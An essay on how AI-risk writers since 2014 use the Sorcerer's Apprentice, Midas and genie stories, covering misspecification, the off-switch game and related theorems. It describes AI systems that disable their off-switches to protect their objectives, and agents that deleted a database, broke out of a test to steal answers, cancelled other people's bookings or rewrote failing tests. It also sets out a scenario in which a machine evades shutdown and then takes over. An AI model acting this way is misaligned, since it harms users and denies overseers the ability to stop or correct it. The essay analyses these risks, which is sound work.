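# The Sorcerer's Apprentice in AI-risk writing since 2014: Russell, Christian and the critics

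## The broom, King Midas and the genie, and who has used them for AI

Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (*Der Zauberlehrling*, 1797) is about a boy who enchants a broom to carry water and then cannot make it stop. Many people know the story better from Walt Disney's film *Fantasia* (1940), where the boy is Mickey Mouse. Since 2014, several writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) have used it to explain how a machine could do serious harm by carrying out its orders, without malice or malfunction. The best known are Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; Brian Christian, who writes books on computing for general readers; and Nate Soares, who headed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, when he took up the tale. Russell tells it alongside the stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp.

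An objective is what people build or tell a system to achieve. Engineers often write it as a function that scores outcomes, which some writers call a utility function. Misspecification is a gap between the objective people give a system and what they want. A boy who wants a full bath and a dry floor, but asks only for water, has misspecified his objective. Reward is the score that engineers use in training to strengthen some of a system's behaviours and weaken others. It has no counterpart in the tale, because nobody trains the broom.

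### What happens in the poem and the film

In Goethe's *Der Zauberlehrling*, a sorcerer's apprentice has memorised his master's words and ritual and wants to work a wonder of his own while the old man is out. He wraps an old broom in rags and sends it to fetch water for a bath. Retellings tend to leave out the wording of his order, which gives a purpose and a manner but doesn't say how much water to bring. In the German text, the water should flow "zum Zwecke" (to serve the purpose) and pour into the bath in a rich, full gush.

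In Goethe's *Der Zauberlehrling*, the apprentice tells the broom to stand still when the bath is full, then realizes he has forgotten the word that would turn it back into a broom. He scolds it, tries to catch it, and finally splits it with an axe. He declares that he can breathe freely again, but then both halves stand up, "a pair of servants" in Richard Stokes's translation, and run for more water. The hall and the steps flood. He calls for his master, who comes home and sends the brooms back into the corner with a few words.

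Disney's version has no dialogue. Mickey commands the broom with gestures, falls asleep, and wakes to a flood. He chops the broom into splinters with an axe, and every splinter grows into a new broom. That image has partly replaced the poem in people's memories. *Uncontrollable Power*, getAbstract's review of Yuval Noah Harari's book *Nexus*, attributes hundreds of brooms to Goethe, whose poem has two.

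The flood happens only because the boy both fails to say how much water he wants and forgets the word that stops the broom, which matters for every use that writers on AI make of the story. He could have avoided it by remembering the word and stopping the broom when the bath was full, as he tries to do, or by asking for twenty buckets, in which case he wouldn't have needed the word.

### The broom beside Midas and the genie

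Midas, a king in Greek legend, asks a god to make everything he touches turn to gold, and his food turns to gold too. The genie grants wishes, usually three, to whoever holds the lamp, and the wisher regrets them. The stories are similar enough that people use them interchangeably, but some of their differences matter when a machine carries out the request.

| | The apprentice | King Midas | The genie |
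|---|---|---|---|
| Who states the wish? | The apprentice, using his master's spell | The king, for himself | Whoever holds the lamp |
| Does the executor act by itself? | Yes, the broom goes back for water again and again | No, gold appears only when the king touches something | Yes, but usually once for each wish |
| Is it hostile? | No, though the apprentice comes to think so | No, the god keeps his promise | It varies with the teller |
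| Can anyone stop it? | The master can; the axe makes two brooms | In Ovid the god lets the king wash the power away in a river; in Russell's telling he starves | The wisher can, with a wish held in reserve |

The Midas story is the clearest illustration of misspecification because nothing else goes wrong, and there is no servant to lose control of. For the same reason, it is a poor illustration of a machine that plans and acts while its owner is elsewhere, since the king does all the touching himself. A genie does act, but the listener wonders whether it twisted the words on purpose. The broom keeps acting unattended and has no ill intent.

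### A wish that leaves something out

Russell first used the stories this way in a comment on the website Edge in November 2014. According to AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, he was worried about machines' ability to make high-quality decisions, meaning decisions that score well by the machine's own utility function, and not about machines becoming conscious. He argued that the function may not match human values, which people find very hard to define, and that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep itself running and to gather resources, because both help it finish its task.

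In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) considered a system that optimises a function of *n* variables when its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*. He wrote that the system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and that if people care about one of those, they may find the solution highly undesirable. Russell called this essentially the old story of the genie, the apprentice or Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." In the sorcerer's house, the water in the bath is among the *k* variables and the state of the floor is among the others.

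Russell treats the three stories as one, which is fair as a point about objectives, since each wisher leaves out something he cares about. But Russell is also concerned about a machine that keeps itself running. The Midas story has no parallel to this, and only the broom comes close, so treating the stories as one obscures a difference that matters to his argument.

Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) shifts the emphasis towards King Midas. In the chapter on "overly intelligent AI", Russell first asks whether humans can stay in control of machines more intelligent than themselves. To explain why better AI might be a bad thing, he then turns to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. According to Russell, Wiener had identified the central difficulty by 1960, which is that people cannot define their true purposes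 completely and correctly. Russell argues that what he calls the standard model, in which people build machines to optimise a fixed objective that they supply, must therefore fail, and he calls this failure the King Midas problem. He mentions the apprentice in only one sentence, drawing on Wiener, who had cited Goethe. The boy tells the broom to fetch water but does not say how much, and he does not know how to make it stop.

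That sentence covers more than the paragraph on Midas does. Leaving out the amount misspecifies the objective, and leaving out a way to stop means a loss of control, which would be a problem even with a fairly good objective. Russell then treats the two separately, without the broom. For misspecification, he imagines a system asked to cure cancer as fast as possible that induces tumours in every living person to run its trials, and another that restores the acidity of the oceans but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air. For control, he imagines a machine sent to fetch coffee that disables its own off-switch, because it cannot fetch the coffee if someone switches it off. The broom fits this last case only loosely, because the apprentice has lost the means of stopping it, whereas the coffee machine disables the switch itself.

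Russell also takes from Wiener a reason why old stories should matter more now than when people first told them. In *God and Golem* (1964) Wiener wrote that a partial view of human purpose had been fairly harmless in the past only because technology was limited. The apprentice, for example, could have flooded the house only slowly if he had carried the water himself.

By then Russell was closely associated with the Midas story. When he received more than $5.5 million from the Open Philanthropy Project for a new research centre at Berkeley, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, said part of the centre's purpose was to avoid repeating the king's mistakes. Russell returned to the apprentice in 2021, when he gave the BBC's Reith Lectures, an annual series of radio talks. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell* page lists the opening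 lecture as "The Biggest Event in Human History". According to *Guilty* (2021), a short note from the British think tank Tomorrow's Company, he told both stories in that lecture, and his apprentice again set the brooms no limit.

In the lecture, Russell defined a machine as intelligent so far as its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives (quoted in McCarty 2021, *Russell on "Living with artificial intelligence"*). McCarty, a scholar of digital humanities, objected that the matching definition for people excludes many kinds of intelligence that they treasure. The definition helps explain the choice of stories because it does not require the objective to be good, so a broom that floods the house very efficiently counts as very intelligent. Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021), by a writer who attended, reports Russell as concluding that a superintelligent machine with the wrong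 objective "stops at nothing to achieve the specified objective."

The genie turns up in Russell's later writing as a joke. Wladawsky-Berger (2022), a technologist summarising Russell's case, quotes the line that people who get three wishes from a genie always spend the third on undoing the first two. The joke works because it assumes people can still undo their mistake. Wladawsky-Berger himself adds *Fantasia*, as a picture of what follows when people unleash forces they do not adequately understand. Russell's complaint is different. He is concerned with purposes that people cannot state in full, a problem that better knowledge of the machinery would not solve. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he proposes that his colleagues build machines that are uncertain what the true objective is.

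### A servant without malice

Soares told the science magazine Nautilus that laypeople who imagine AI going wrong often think of the *Terminator* films, in which machines turn on humanity, but that the Disney cartoon illustrates the danger much better. Mickey's broom "fulfills the task it was given all too well", without rebelling or acquiring a will of its own. Mickey wants a full cauldron, and flooding the workshop is one way to be extra confident that it is full and will stay full.

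Goethe anticipated the layman's mistake of seeing malice in a machine. As the water rises, his apprentice cries "Das ist Tücke!" ("This is malice!") and thinks he sees it in the broom's face. Nothing in the plot supports him, and the master stops the broom without a struggle by saying the right words.

Soares thought the cartoon, his favourite illustration, showed only the less important part of the problem. Mickey, he said, had successfully "aimed" his system, and things still went badly. Soares was more concerned that nobody yet understood well how to aim a highly capable system at all. Engineers who reward the behaviour they like may end up with a system whose goals are only loosely related to that behaviour.

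*The Alignment Problem* (Christian, 2020) takes its title from researchers' name for the risk that systems people try to teach will not do what they want or expect. Its cases include software that sorts job applicants and software that informs bail and parole decisions, so the danger is already present and involves ordinary people. The introduction, which SuperSummary's study guide reprints at length, puts "we" in the apprentice's place. Christian writes that as machine learning spreads and grows more powerful, people will increasingly conjure a force that is "autonomous but totally compliant", give it instructions, and then scramble to stop it when the instructions prove imprecise or incomplete.

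The phrase mostly fits. The broom is autonomous because it works without supervision, and compliant because it never refuses the job. But it doesn't obey when the boy tells it to stop, because only the word he has forgotten counts as an order to stop.

SuperSummary's commentary makes the apprentice a symbol of systems that execute commands "too literally", which is close to Christian's meaning but not the same. An over-literal servant has misunderstood what someone meant, whereas Christian blames the instructions. An incomplete instruction can do damage even when the servant knows what the person giving it meant, if the servant acts on the instruction and not on that knowledge.

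Christian's broom also doesn't entirely fit his subject. A 2021 review of *The Alignment Problem* quotes the book as being about systems that learn from data without being explicitly programmed. In a later chapter, Christian compares designing rewards with raising children, who outsmart their parents' rules and incentives because they have every motive to. He adds that learning systems have immense computing power and almost endless attempts to find a loophole. A child who games a sticker chart resembles such a system much more closely than a broom that receives one spoken order.

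### The axe, and agents that keep going

Most of these writers discuss only the flood, but the journalist Tom Chivers also discusses the axe. In *AI: Brooms on a mission* (Chivers, 2019), a Church Times piece edited from his book *The AI Does Not Hate You*, he supposes that the broom is a system choosing whatever action seems most likely to keep the cauldron full. Such a system has little reason to stop caring about the cauldron or to let a human rewrite its utility function, because almost any change would make the cauldron less likely to be full. It therefore resists reprogramming, he says, for the same reason that the broom disliked Mickey's axe.

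He supports this with the example of Odysseus, who has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows that the Sirens' song will change what he wants. He also reports the AI researcher Murray Shanahan's remark that people generally want a system's goals to stay the same, which complicates the worry. A machine that abandons its search for a cancer cure after three days to take up ornithology is useless.

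This reads too much into the broom, though. It doesn't dodge or defend itself in either version. The apprentice splits it with an axe, and magic turns the pieces into new brooms. The scene is still a useful example of an improvised shutdown that makes matters worse, and it doesn't require any theory about what the broom prefers.

By 2026 writers could cite real incidents instead of imagined ones. *AIs as Modern Genies* (2026), by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan, is about AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps with access to real accounts, files and money. It begins with incidents from that year. An agent on a routine job ran into a problem and deleted a company's database and all its backups. An unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a hacking test and into another company's systems to steal the answers. Another agent got its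 user into a full gym class by finding out how to cancel other people's reservations.

The gym class is the closest everyday example of Russell's 2014 formula. The user's objective covered one reservation and left everyone else's unconstrained, and the agent changed them. The database fits less well, because deleting it was not part of doing what the user asked. It seems more like careless damage done in the course of the task.

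Schneier and Raghavan treat the tales of Midas, the apprentice's broom and the golem of Prague as genie stories, in which a wish is granted exactly as worded and the wisher regrets it. The golem is a clay figure that protects its community so ceaselessly that people have to stop it. They propose a "genie coefficient" to measure how far an agent strays from what a person meant. Their sharpest observation is that ordinary software usually fails by freezing or crashing, whereas agents increasingly fail by continuing down a path that nobody wants. This describes the broom and the golem, but hardly Midas.

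### Harari's objection

The historian Yuval Noah Harari opens *Nexus*, his 2024 book on information networks, with Goethe's poem, then criticizes it. He pairs the apprentice with Phaethon, the boy in Greek myth who insists on driving the sun god's chariot and nearly burns up the earth. This pairing makes the apprentice someone who took on more than he could manage, whereas the comparison with Midas makes him someone who asked for the wrong thing. Harari draws the lesson "never summon powers you cannot control", and says that humanity has already ignored it by summoning "billions of enchanted brooms", including chatbots and drones. Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* calls the poem a guiding metaphor of the book.

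Harari objects that people who look to such fables for advice learn only to wait for a god or a sorcerer. He considers this extremely dangerous because it encourages people to give up responsibility. His larger complaint is that the fables are wrong about where power comes from. In both, one person acquires enormous power and then abuses it out of hubris and greed, so the fault seems to lie in individual psychology. Harari argues that human power always comes from large numbers of people cooperating. Networks of cooperation hold together partly through fictions, and people who receive bad information make bad decisions however wise and kind they are. He therefore concludes that our problem is "a network problem", noting that most Germans in 1933 were not psychopaths.

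A defender of the tale can point to the apprentice's character. Midas is greedy and Phaethon shows hubris, but Goethe's apprentice is only a little vain about his talents, and in Harari's own summary he wants to make his chores easier. He has no great power of his own. He uses a spell that someone else worked out and that he only half knows, much as an office worker might run an AI agent on the company's files.

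More importantly, Russell and Soares use the story to show what happens after somebody has set an objective, not to explain how humanity comes by its power. The mechanism does not depend on how many people set the objective. In *Human Compatible*, Russell's example of damage already done is the software that selects what people see on social media, which firms, rather than one person, built to maximise advertising revenue. Tomorrow's Company applied the moral of the Reith Lecture to boardrooms, saying that the true enemy is companies that maximise where they should optimise. If anything, a committee will find it harder than a lone apprentice to say everything it cares about, since its members care about different things.

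This answers Harari's point about the flood, but much of his criticism stands. The sorcerer's workshop contains no institutions, so the story doesn't cover why a company releases an agent it cannot reliably stop, whether its rivals would let it wait, or who had the authority to forbid the release. Schneier and Raghavan come closer to these questions when they write that AI has changed how quickly someone grants the wish "and how few people have to agree before it's granted."

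Harari is right about the ending. The poem closes with an expert who knows the word that stops the broom. Writers who apply the poem to AI tend to leave him out, sensibly, because they have no equivalent for him. Readers still look for him, and a commenter on Schneier and Raghavan's essay asked where Yen Sid, the sorcerer in *Fantasia*, was now that people needed him.

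## Why a broom that does as it is told floods the house

The tale illustrates an argument about machines that have an explicit objective and choose whatever action scores best on it. Trained systems may not have such objectives, but the reasoning is easiest to follow for a machine that does. The argument applies whether or not the machine understands what its owner meant, as long as it acts on the objective. The apprentice's incomplete order and his forgotten stop word raise separate problems.

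### What an objective leaves out

Russell claimed in 2014 only that an optimiser will "often" push the variables missing from its objective to extreme values. This happens when changing those variables helps it score higher. If the broom can get a little more water into the bath by letting a little more onto the floor, it will do so, because the water on the floor doesn't lower its score. An optimiser goes on making such trade-offs until it reaches a physical limit. The broom has no reason to change the colour of the curtains, because that doesn't affect how much water gets into the bath.

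In *Human Compatible*, Russell illustrates the problem with literal obedience using a self-driving car whose passenger asks to reach the airport as fast as possible. If the car takes this literally, it drives at 180 miles per hour and the passenger goes to prison. Adding a rule constrains only the variable that the rule covers. If the passenger adds that the car must keep to the speed limit, it accelerates and brakes as hard as it can and swerves through traffic to hold its maximum speed in between. It may even push other cars out of the way.

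Russell thinks that repairing an objective by adding what it left out works for self-driving cars. With enough repairs, the car drives roughly like a skilled person in a bit of a hurry. Engineers can find most of the omissions in simulators, or over millions of test miles with a professional driver ready to take over. He does not expect this to work for a superintelligent system that can affect the whole world, because nobody can simulate the world well enough to find the omissions in advance, and nobody can try again after a disaster.

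### Filling one cauldron

Soares gave Mickey's broom an objective that looks much more modest than "as fast as possible": a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. Adding water to a full cauldron earns nothing, but the broom can't be certain that the cauldron is full. There may be a slow leak, or "full" may mean slightly above the brim. The broom therefore picks the action with the highest expected score, which here is the probability that the cauldron is full.

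Suppose, to use invented numbers, that stopping when the cauldron looks full gives a 0.95 probability that it is full, and that continuing to pour raises this to 0.999. The broom's score doesn't include the state of the floor, so the broom keeps pouring for the extra 0.049 and floods the workshop, though Mickey would gladly risk a slightly low cauldron to keep the floor dry.

The apprentice could subtract a penalty for a flood from the broom's score. If continuing to pour is certain to cause a flood, any penalty above 0.049 makes the broom stop. If the broom sees badly, and stopping scores only 0.6, the penalty must be above 0.399. The penalty discourages only flooding, so the broom can still make a full cauldron more likely by nailing the workshop door shut to keep anyone from coming in and drawing water off.

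Telling the broom to "just fill it once" would not have helped Mickey, because the score already amounts to that instruction. The task is limited, but the effort of making sure it is done has no limit, since a probability can always move closer to 1. A broom with time and water to spare gains by raising it from 0.999 to 0.9999, and so on. An order for twenty buckets would have saved Goethe's apprentice, but it would not solve the problem with this kind of broom. Asked for at least twenty, it would carry a few more in case it had miscounted, and asked for exactly twenty, it would keep recounting them.

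Penalising effort helps. If each bucket carries a penalty of 0.001, the broom stops once another bucket adds less than that to the probability of success, though somebody has to choose the penalty and remember to penalise things other than buckets. Another idea is to let the broom accept any plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of success, but the flooding plan also passes that test, and nothing in the rule favours the dry one. Soares wanted a system that does not try too hard, which is difficult to write as a formula.

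Soares uses probabilities to explain why a machine might behave like the broom in Disney's cartoon, though neither Disney's broom nor Goethe's calculates anything.

### When an incomplete objective is certain to do harm

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a proof in place of the examples. It starts from King Midas, and its model is close to Russell's. The world has *L* attributes that a person cares about, and the machine's objective covers only *J* of them. More of any attribute is better for the person, but all of them draw on the same limited resources, and each has a minimum level. The machine's score rises with every attribute in its objective. The machine changes the world step by step and eventually reaches the highest score possible.

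Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its minimum. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise one that is in the objective, and score higher, so the process would not have settled. Russell said only that this happens "often", but it always happens in their model because all the attributes compete for the same resources.

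An attribute at its minimum need not be a disaster, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out, and their main theorem gives the conditions under which it is. Take any level of well-being, however low. Optimising any incomplete objective will eventually leave the person at or below that level if two conditions hold:

- At least one missing attribute can fall far enough.
- For every level of well-being, the feasible worlds that reach it form a bounded set (in their terms, a compact one). Roughly, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.

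Diminishing returns and some technical assumptions are enough to satisfy the second condition. The theorem holds whichever attributes the designer included and whatever method the machine uses. Conversely, if the second condition fails, a machine can pursue at least one incomplete objective to the limit without such a loss.

Their example is a system that recommends content to users. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. An even split gives 5 to each and a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, the system scores best by raising both to about 7.1 and leaving the other two at zero, which gives a total utility of about 14. Utility rises at first and later falls, much as the first few buckets were just what the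 apprentice wanted. The loss in this example is limited because, under the formula, lowering an attribute below zero frees no further resources. The unlimited losses in the theorem require attributes that can get much worse than that.

The conclusion also assumes that the machine never stops optimising. A broom that wore out after ten buckets would do no harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two other ways to avoid the harm. In one, the machine leaves every attribute missing from its score unchanged, so a suitably chosen score rises only when the person gains. They expect this to be hard, since the machine would have to avoid disturbing many things that nobody has listed. Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* cites a 2019 result by Shah and colleagues in support of a similar idea, that a robot that doesn't know what an attribute is worth to people will generally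 avoid changing it.

The second remedy is for the person to keep revising the objective. This achieves nothing against the worst possible machine, which could instantly ruin an attribute missing from the objective for a trivial gain, so the only safe policy is to switch it off at once. Revision works better with a machine that never wastes resources, and so gives something up only to gain something that counts. The person can then list the attributes that matter most at the moment, let the machine work for a while, and change the list before the machine goes too far. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this improves the outcome until the most important attributes matter equally, as long as the machine changes the world slowly compared with the pace of revision. Combining revision with the first remedy leads to the best possible outcome. Either way, the person must be able to interrupt the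 machine, which the apprentice can't do with his broom.

### The missing stop word

With a working stop word, the apprentice could have halted the broom before his vague order did more than wet the floor. Russell argues that a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its own off switch. In *Human Compatible*, a machine sent for coffee disables its switch as a step towards getting the coffee, like finding the kitchen, and needs no survival instinct to do so. The same reasoning applies to a machine that cures cancer or calculates the digits of pi. Russell remarks that this makes Isaac Asimov's fictional law requiring robots to protect themselves unnecessary.

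The cauldron example shows roughly how large the incentive is. Suppose Mickey has a one-in-ten chance of stopping the broom early and leaving the cauldron half full. The broom's 0.999 then drops to about 0.9, so hiding the axe would gain it about 0.1, twice as much as all the extra pouring. This assumes that the broom can predict what Mickey will do and prevent it. A thermostat also has a fixed objective, but its off-switch isn't a concern because it can do neither.

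The logician Moshe Vardi proposed telling the robot to fetch the coffee but not to disable its off-switch. Russell answers that a robot could obey this rule and still surround the switch with a moat full of piranhas. He compares such rules to tax law, where people with a strong incentive have found loopholes for thousands of years. Vardi's rule has the same weakness as the flood penalty because it covers only what its author thought to list.

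### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell would do away with the fixed objective. *Human Compatible* sets out three principles for designers of AI systems: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. These preferences include everything a person might care about, however far in the future, so they include a dry floor even though nobody has mentioned it.

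A machine's uncertainty about its objective matters most when someone tries to stop it. Russell writes that a machine sure of its objective will ignore people who jump up and down and scream at it to stop, because nothing they do can change that objective. An uncertain machine can treat the screaming as evidence that it has the objective wrong. Almost anything Goethe's apprentice says once the bath is full would stop a broom that worked on Russell's principles, even without the stop word.

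*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) turned this idea into a small mathematical model. A robot is considering an action and moves first. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human, but only the human knows how good the action would be.

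Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because a rational human allows the action when it is good and presses the switch when it is bad.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell gives the example of a robot assistant that could book its owner into an expensive hotel. The booking may be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average, and asking first is worth 18. The difference of 8 is the expected harm that her veto prevents.

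Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, waiting for the human's decision is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The decision is free information, which cannot lower the expected result of a choice. The proof requires the decision to be related to the action's value. If the switch went off at random, waiting would sometimes lead to acting and sometimes to doing nothing, and the robot would do at least as well by choosing the better of the two itself.

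Real people fall somewhere between judging perfectly and deciding at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off-switch. The next table extends the invented example to a human who makes the wrong decision 5 per cent of the time, in either direction.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting, human never errs | Value of waiting, human errs 5% of the time |
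|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.90 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| 0.95 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

If the robot is 95% sure it is right, it gains nothing by waiting for the fallible human, and at 99% it does better to bypass her. In this simple version, waiting helps only while the human's error rate is lower than the robot's chance of being wrong.

Later work has focused on the assumption that the human is rational. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the model so that the robot cannot always trust the human to be rational. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first sends the robot a signal about her preferences. The paper confirms that the robot never disables its switch if she is fully rational. If her rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only when it is uncertain, and uncertainty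 is not always enough, as the 0.99 row shows. The 2025 model also assumes that both sides know the robot's starting beliefs, which the paper describes as unlikely in practice.

A robot with no idea what people want is useless, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot does the most good when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Exaggerating the uncertainty strengthens the robot's incentive to wait but lowers its value, and the loss is steeper when it has more actions to choose from.

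### Whether the deference lasts

As a machine learns about people, it moves down the table and has less reason to wait with every row. Russell raises this difficulty in *Human Compatible* and agrees that the machine may eventually stop deferring. This does no harm if the machine began by giving some probability, however small, to its owner's real preferences. It will then converge on those preferences and do what she would have done, so she will never want to switch it off.

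A machine can go wrong if it rules out what people actually value from the start. Russell imagines a robot that is certain its owner values a paperclip at between 25 and 75 cents, when she values it at 12. The robot will become more and more confident that the answer is 25, and will stop asking. In his larger example, a machine has a long list of environmental concerns that does not include the colour of the sky. If an orange sky would help it control sea level and rainfall slightly better, it turns the sky orange. This is the omitted-variables problem again, but now the variable is missing from the list of things the machine thinks people might care about.

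Russell argues that the machine should never rule out a preference that people could have. When people make puzzling choices, it should infer that its list of possible preferences is missing something. He admits that this is hard in practice, and wrote in 2019 that he knew of no working example.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have a more serious version of the objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains it with a machine that has learned to care about people's favourite colour and otherwise wants paperclips. Its makers see the mistake and try to switch it off, arguing that it should let them because they know their favourite colour and it doesn't. The machine asks what the colour is, learns that it is red, and then kills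 everyone and fills the universe with red paperclips.

A machine that can foresee its own learning can therefore also keep itself running, find out everything it needs to know, and then act. In the game above, a robot that disabled its switch and then discovered whether the action was worth +10 or −10 could expect 6. That is the same as it could expect from waiting for a perfect human, and more than the 5.5 from waiting for a fallible one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already acknowledged this gap in 2016. Pressing the switch is the only source of information in their model, and they wrote that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide.

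*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* also reports an exchange between the two men. Russell objected that the criticism understates what a machine gains by searching for human preferences. If someone asks for the square root of a trillion-digit number, he said, writing down a proven method for finding it is real progress. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. But if the rule leads to something people don't want, he said, the machine will do it anyway and have no reason to let anyone stop it. Russell maintained that the machine would let itself be switched off, for the reasons in the original paper.

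Russell and Yudkowsky both accept that a machine with the right rule would never need stopping, so their dispute is about a rule that is slightly wrong. Yudkowsky has the stronger argument there, at least for a machine capable enough to study people while keeping them away from the switch. The off-switch theorem compares waiting with acting at once or shutting down, and does not cover a machine that can take over first and learn afterwards. Weaker machines depend on people to tell them when they have gone wrong, and Russell's proposal still gives them a reason to stop when somebody shouts at them, which the apprentice's broom lacked.

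## Would a clever machine misunderstand its orders?

A machine can fail to do what someone wants because it misreads the request. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute debate with Russell, *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations*, the psychologist Steven Pinker complained that people who ask a voice assistant for fast-food restaurants other than McDonald's get a list of nearby McDonald's. A machine can also read the request correctly but have the wrong objective. If engineers tell a system only to hold the water behind a dam at a set level, it may flood a town that they didn't mention. Or a machine may interpret correctly what people meant but not act on it. A coding agent might rewrite the tests that its program keeps failing and then, if asked, say correctly that its user wouldn't have wanted that.

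Better comprehension would help only the voice assistant. The dam system already understands its instruction, and the coding agent already gives the right answer. The last two failures often overlap, because a machine can know that its objective is wrong, but they need different fixes. Engineers can add the town to the dam system's objective, but the coding agent needs some reason to act on what it knows.

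Goethe's poem gives only the apprentice's side, so it doesn't settle why the broom keeps going when he shouts at it to stand still. The broom isn't stupid, since it finds its way to the river without him mentioning it. It may hear his shouts only as noise, or it may understand him perfectly and go on because its task is to fetch water.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, took the tale to be about interpretation. In his 1984 epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, he predicted that people would stop writing detailed code and instead express their wishes to "intention-understanding programs". He warned that the more freedom people give these programs to choose the means, the more likely people are to discover too late that "our goals were misinterpreted, perhaps even maliciously". He gave Faust, the apprentice and W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw* as examples. His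 phrase also covers a program that understands its orders and deliberately twists them. Minsky also doubted that people have clear wishes. He suggested that a person offered three wishes by a genie might well begin by asking what they want most.

*Semantic Vector Spaces for Broadening Consideration of Consequences* (Summers Stay, 2018) treats AI safety as a version of the problem of getting machines to understand language. In its example, a boy hits a baseball through a window and his mother says "don't do that again". She could mean that he should never swing a bat, or only that he shouldn't break that particular window. The boy knows she means something in between because he has a lifetime of experience and wants roughly what she wants. If understanding people always required sharing their wants, a machine that understood them would already be close to safe.

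### The case that a brilliant machine would know better

Pinker's objection starts from the same link between intelligence and understanding. He made it in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, and again in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, an essay whose introduction lists the apprentice among centuries of scares, along with Frankenstein and the Y2K bug. His targets are the genie and King Midas. The argument runs roughly as follows:

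1. A machine that could wreck the world through a badly worded goal would have to be brilliant.
2. Intelligence includes the ability to balance conflicting goals and to work out from context what a speaker intends.
3. A brilliant machine would therefore know what its owner meant.
4. A machine that knows what its owner meant will act on it.
5. So a badly worded goal will not lead a brilliant machine to catastrophe.

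Pinker argues that a machine clever enough to rewire brains would not wreak havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". He writes that only in a television comedy would a robot told to kill the light pull out a pistol and shoot it. He also argues that the scenario requires designers brilliant enough to build such a machine yet foolish enough to give it control of everything without testing it.

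The first three steps are plausible for the disasters Pinker has in mind, though a machine needn't be brilliant to delete a company's database. The problem is the fourth step, which he never states. In the same article he argues that a clever machine need not want to dominate anyone, because goals are separate from intelligence: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." If so, a machine can also be smart enough to know what its owner wants without wanting it too.

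Similarly, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues, in a passage that Russell quotes, that no program could be smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals without understanding the problems it was causing for people. In *Human Compatible*, Russell replies that such behaviour is inevitable. If the best plan for reaching the goals causes problems for people, the goals must have left out something people value. The machine may be well aware of the problems, but it will not count them as problems because they have no place in its objective.

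Russell overstates his disagreement with Brooks here. Brooks denies that a program could do such damage without understanding that it was doing so, but Russell's machine may understand this perfectly well. Both can therefore be right, and the danger to society would be the same.

Russell answers Pinker similarly in *Human Compatible*. He writes that engineers have known how to make machines balance conflicting goals since the early days of decision theory, but that the goals a machine is given never include everything people care about. Under the standard model, nothing makes the machine take the rest into account.

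When they debated in 2020, Pinker moved from an argument about intelligence to one about engineering. He said that even stupid artefacts have more than one goal, since a car has brakes and a catalytic converter as well as an engine. He added that an AI that avoids idiotic side effects is simply AI, just as a bridge that doesn't fall down is simply a bridge. Russell answered that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean always behaving as people wish. That definition removes the danger, but engineers still have to work out how to build such a machine.

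This is a better argument than the one about misunderstanding, because it gives a reason for the fourth step: companies will build machines that act on what people mean, since customers won't want any other kind. Whether they succeed depends on engineering and incentives, so a definition of intelligence can't settle it. Pinker has also argued that advanced societies have a culture of safety that will deal with the risks. Russell replies in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019) that such a culture consists of people pointing out how things could fail, as he was doing.

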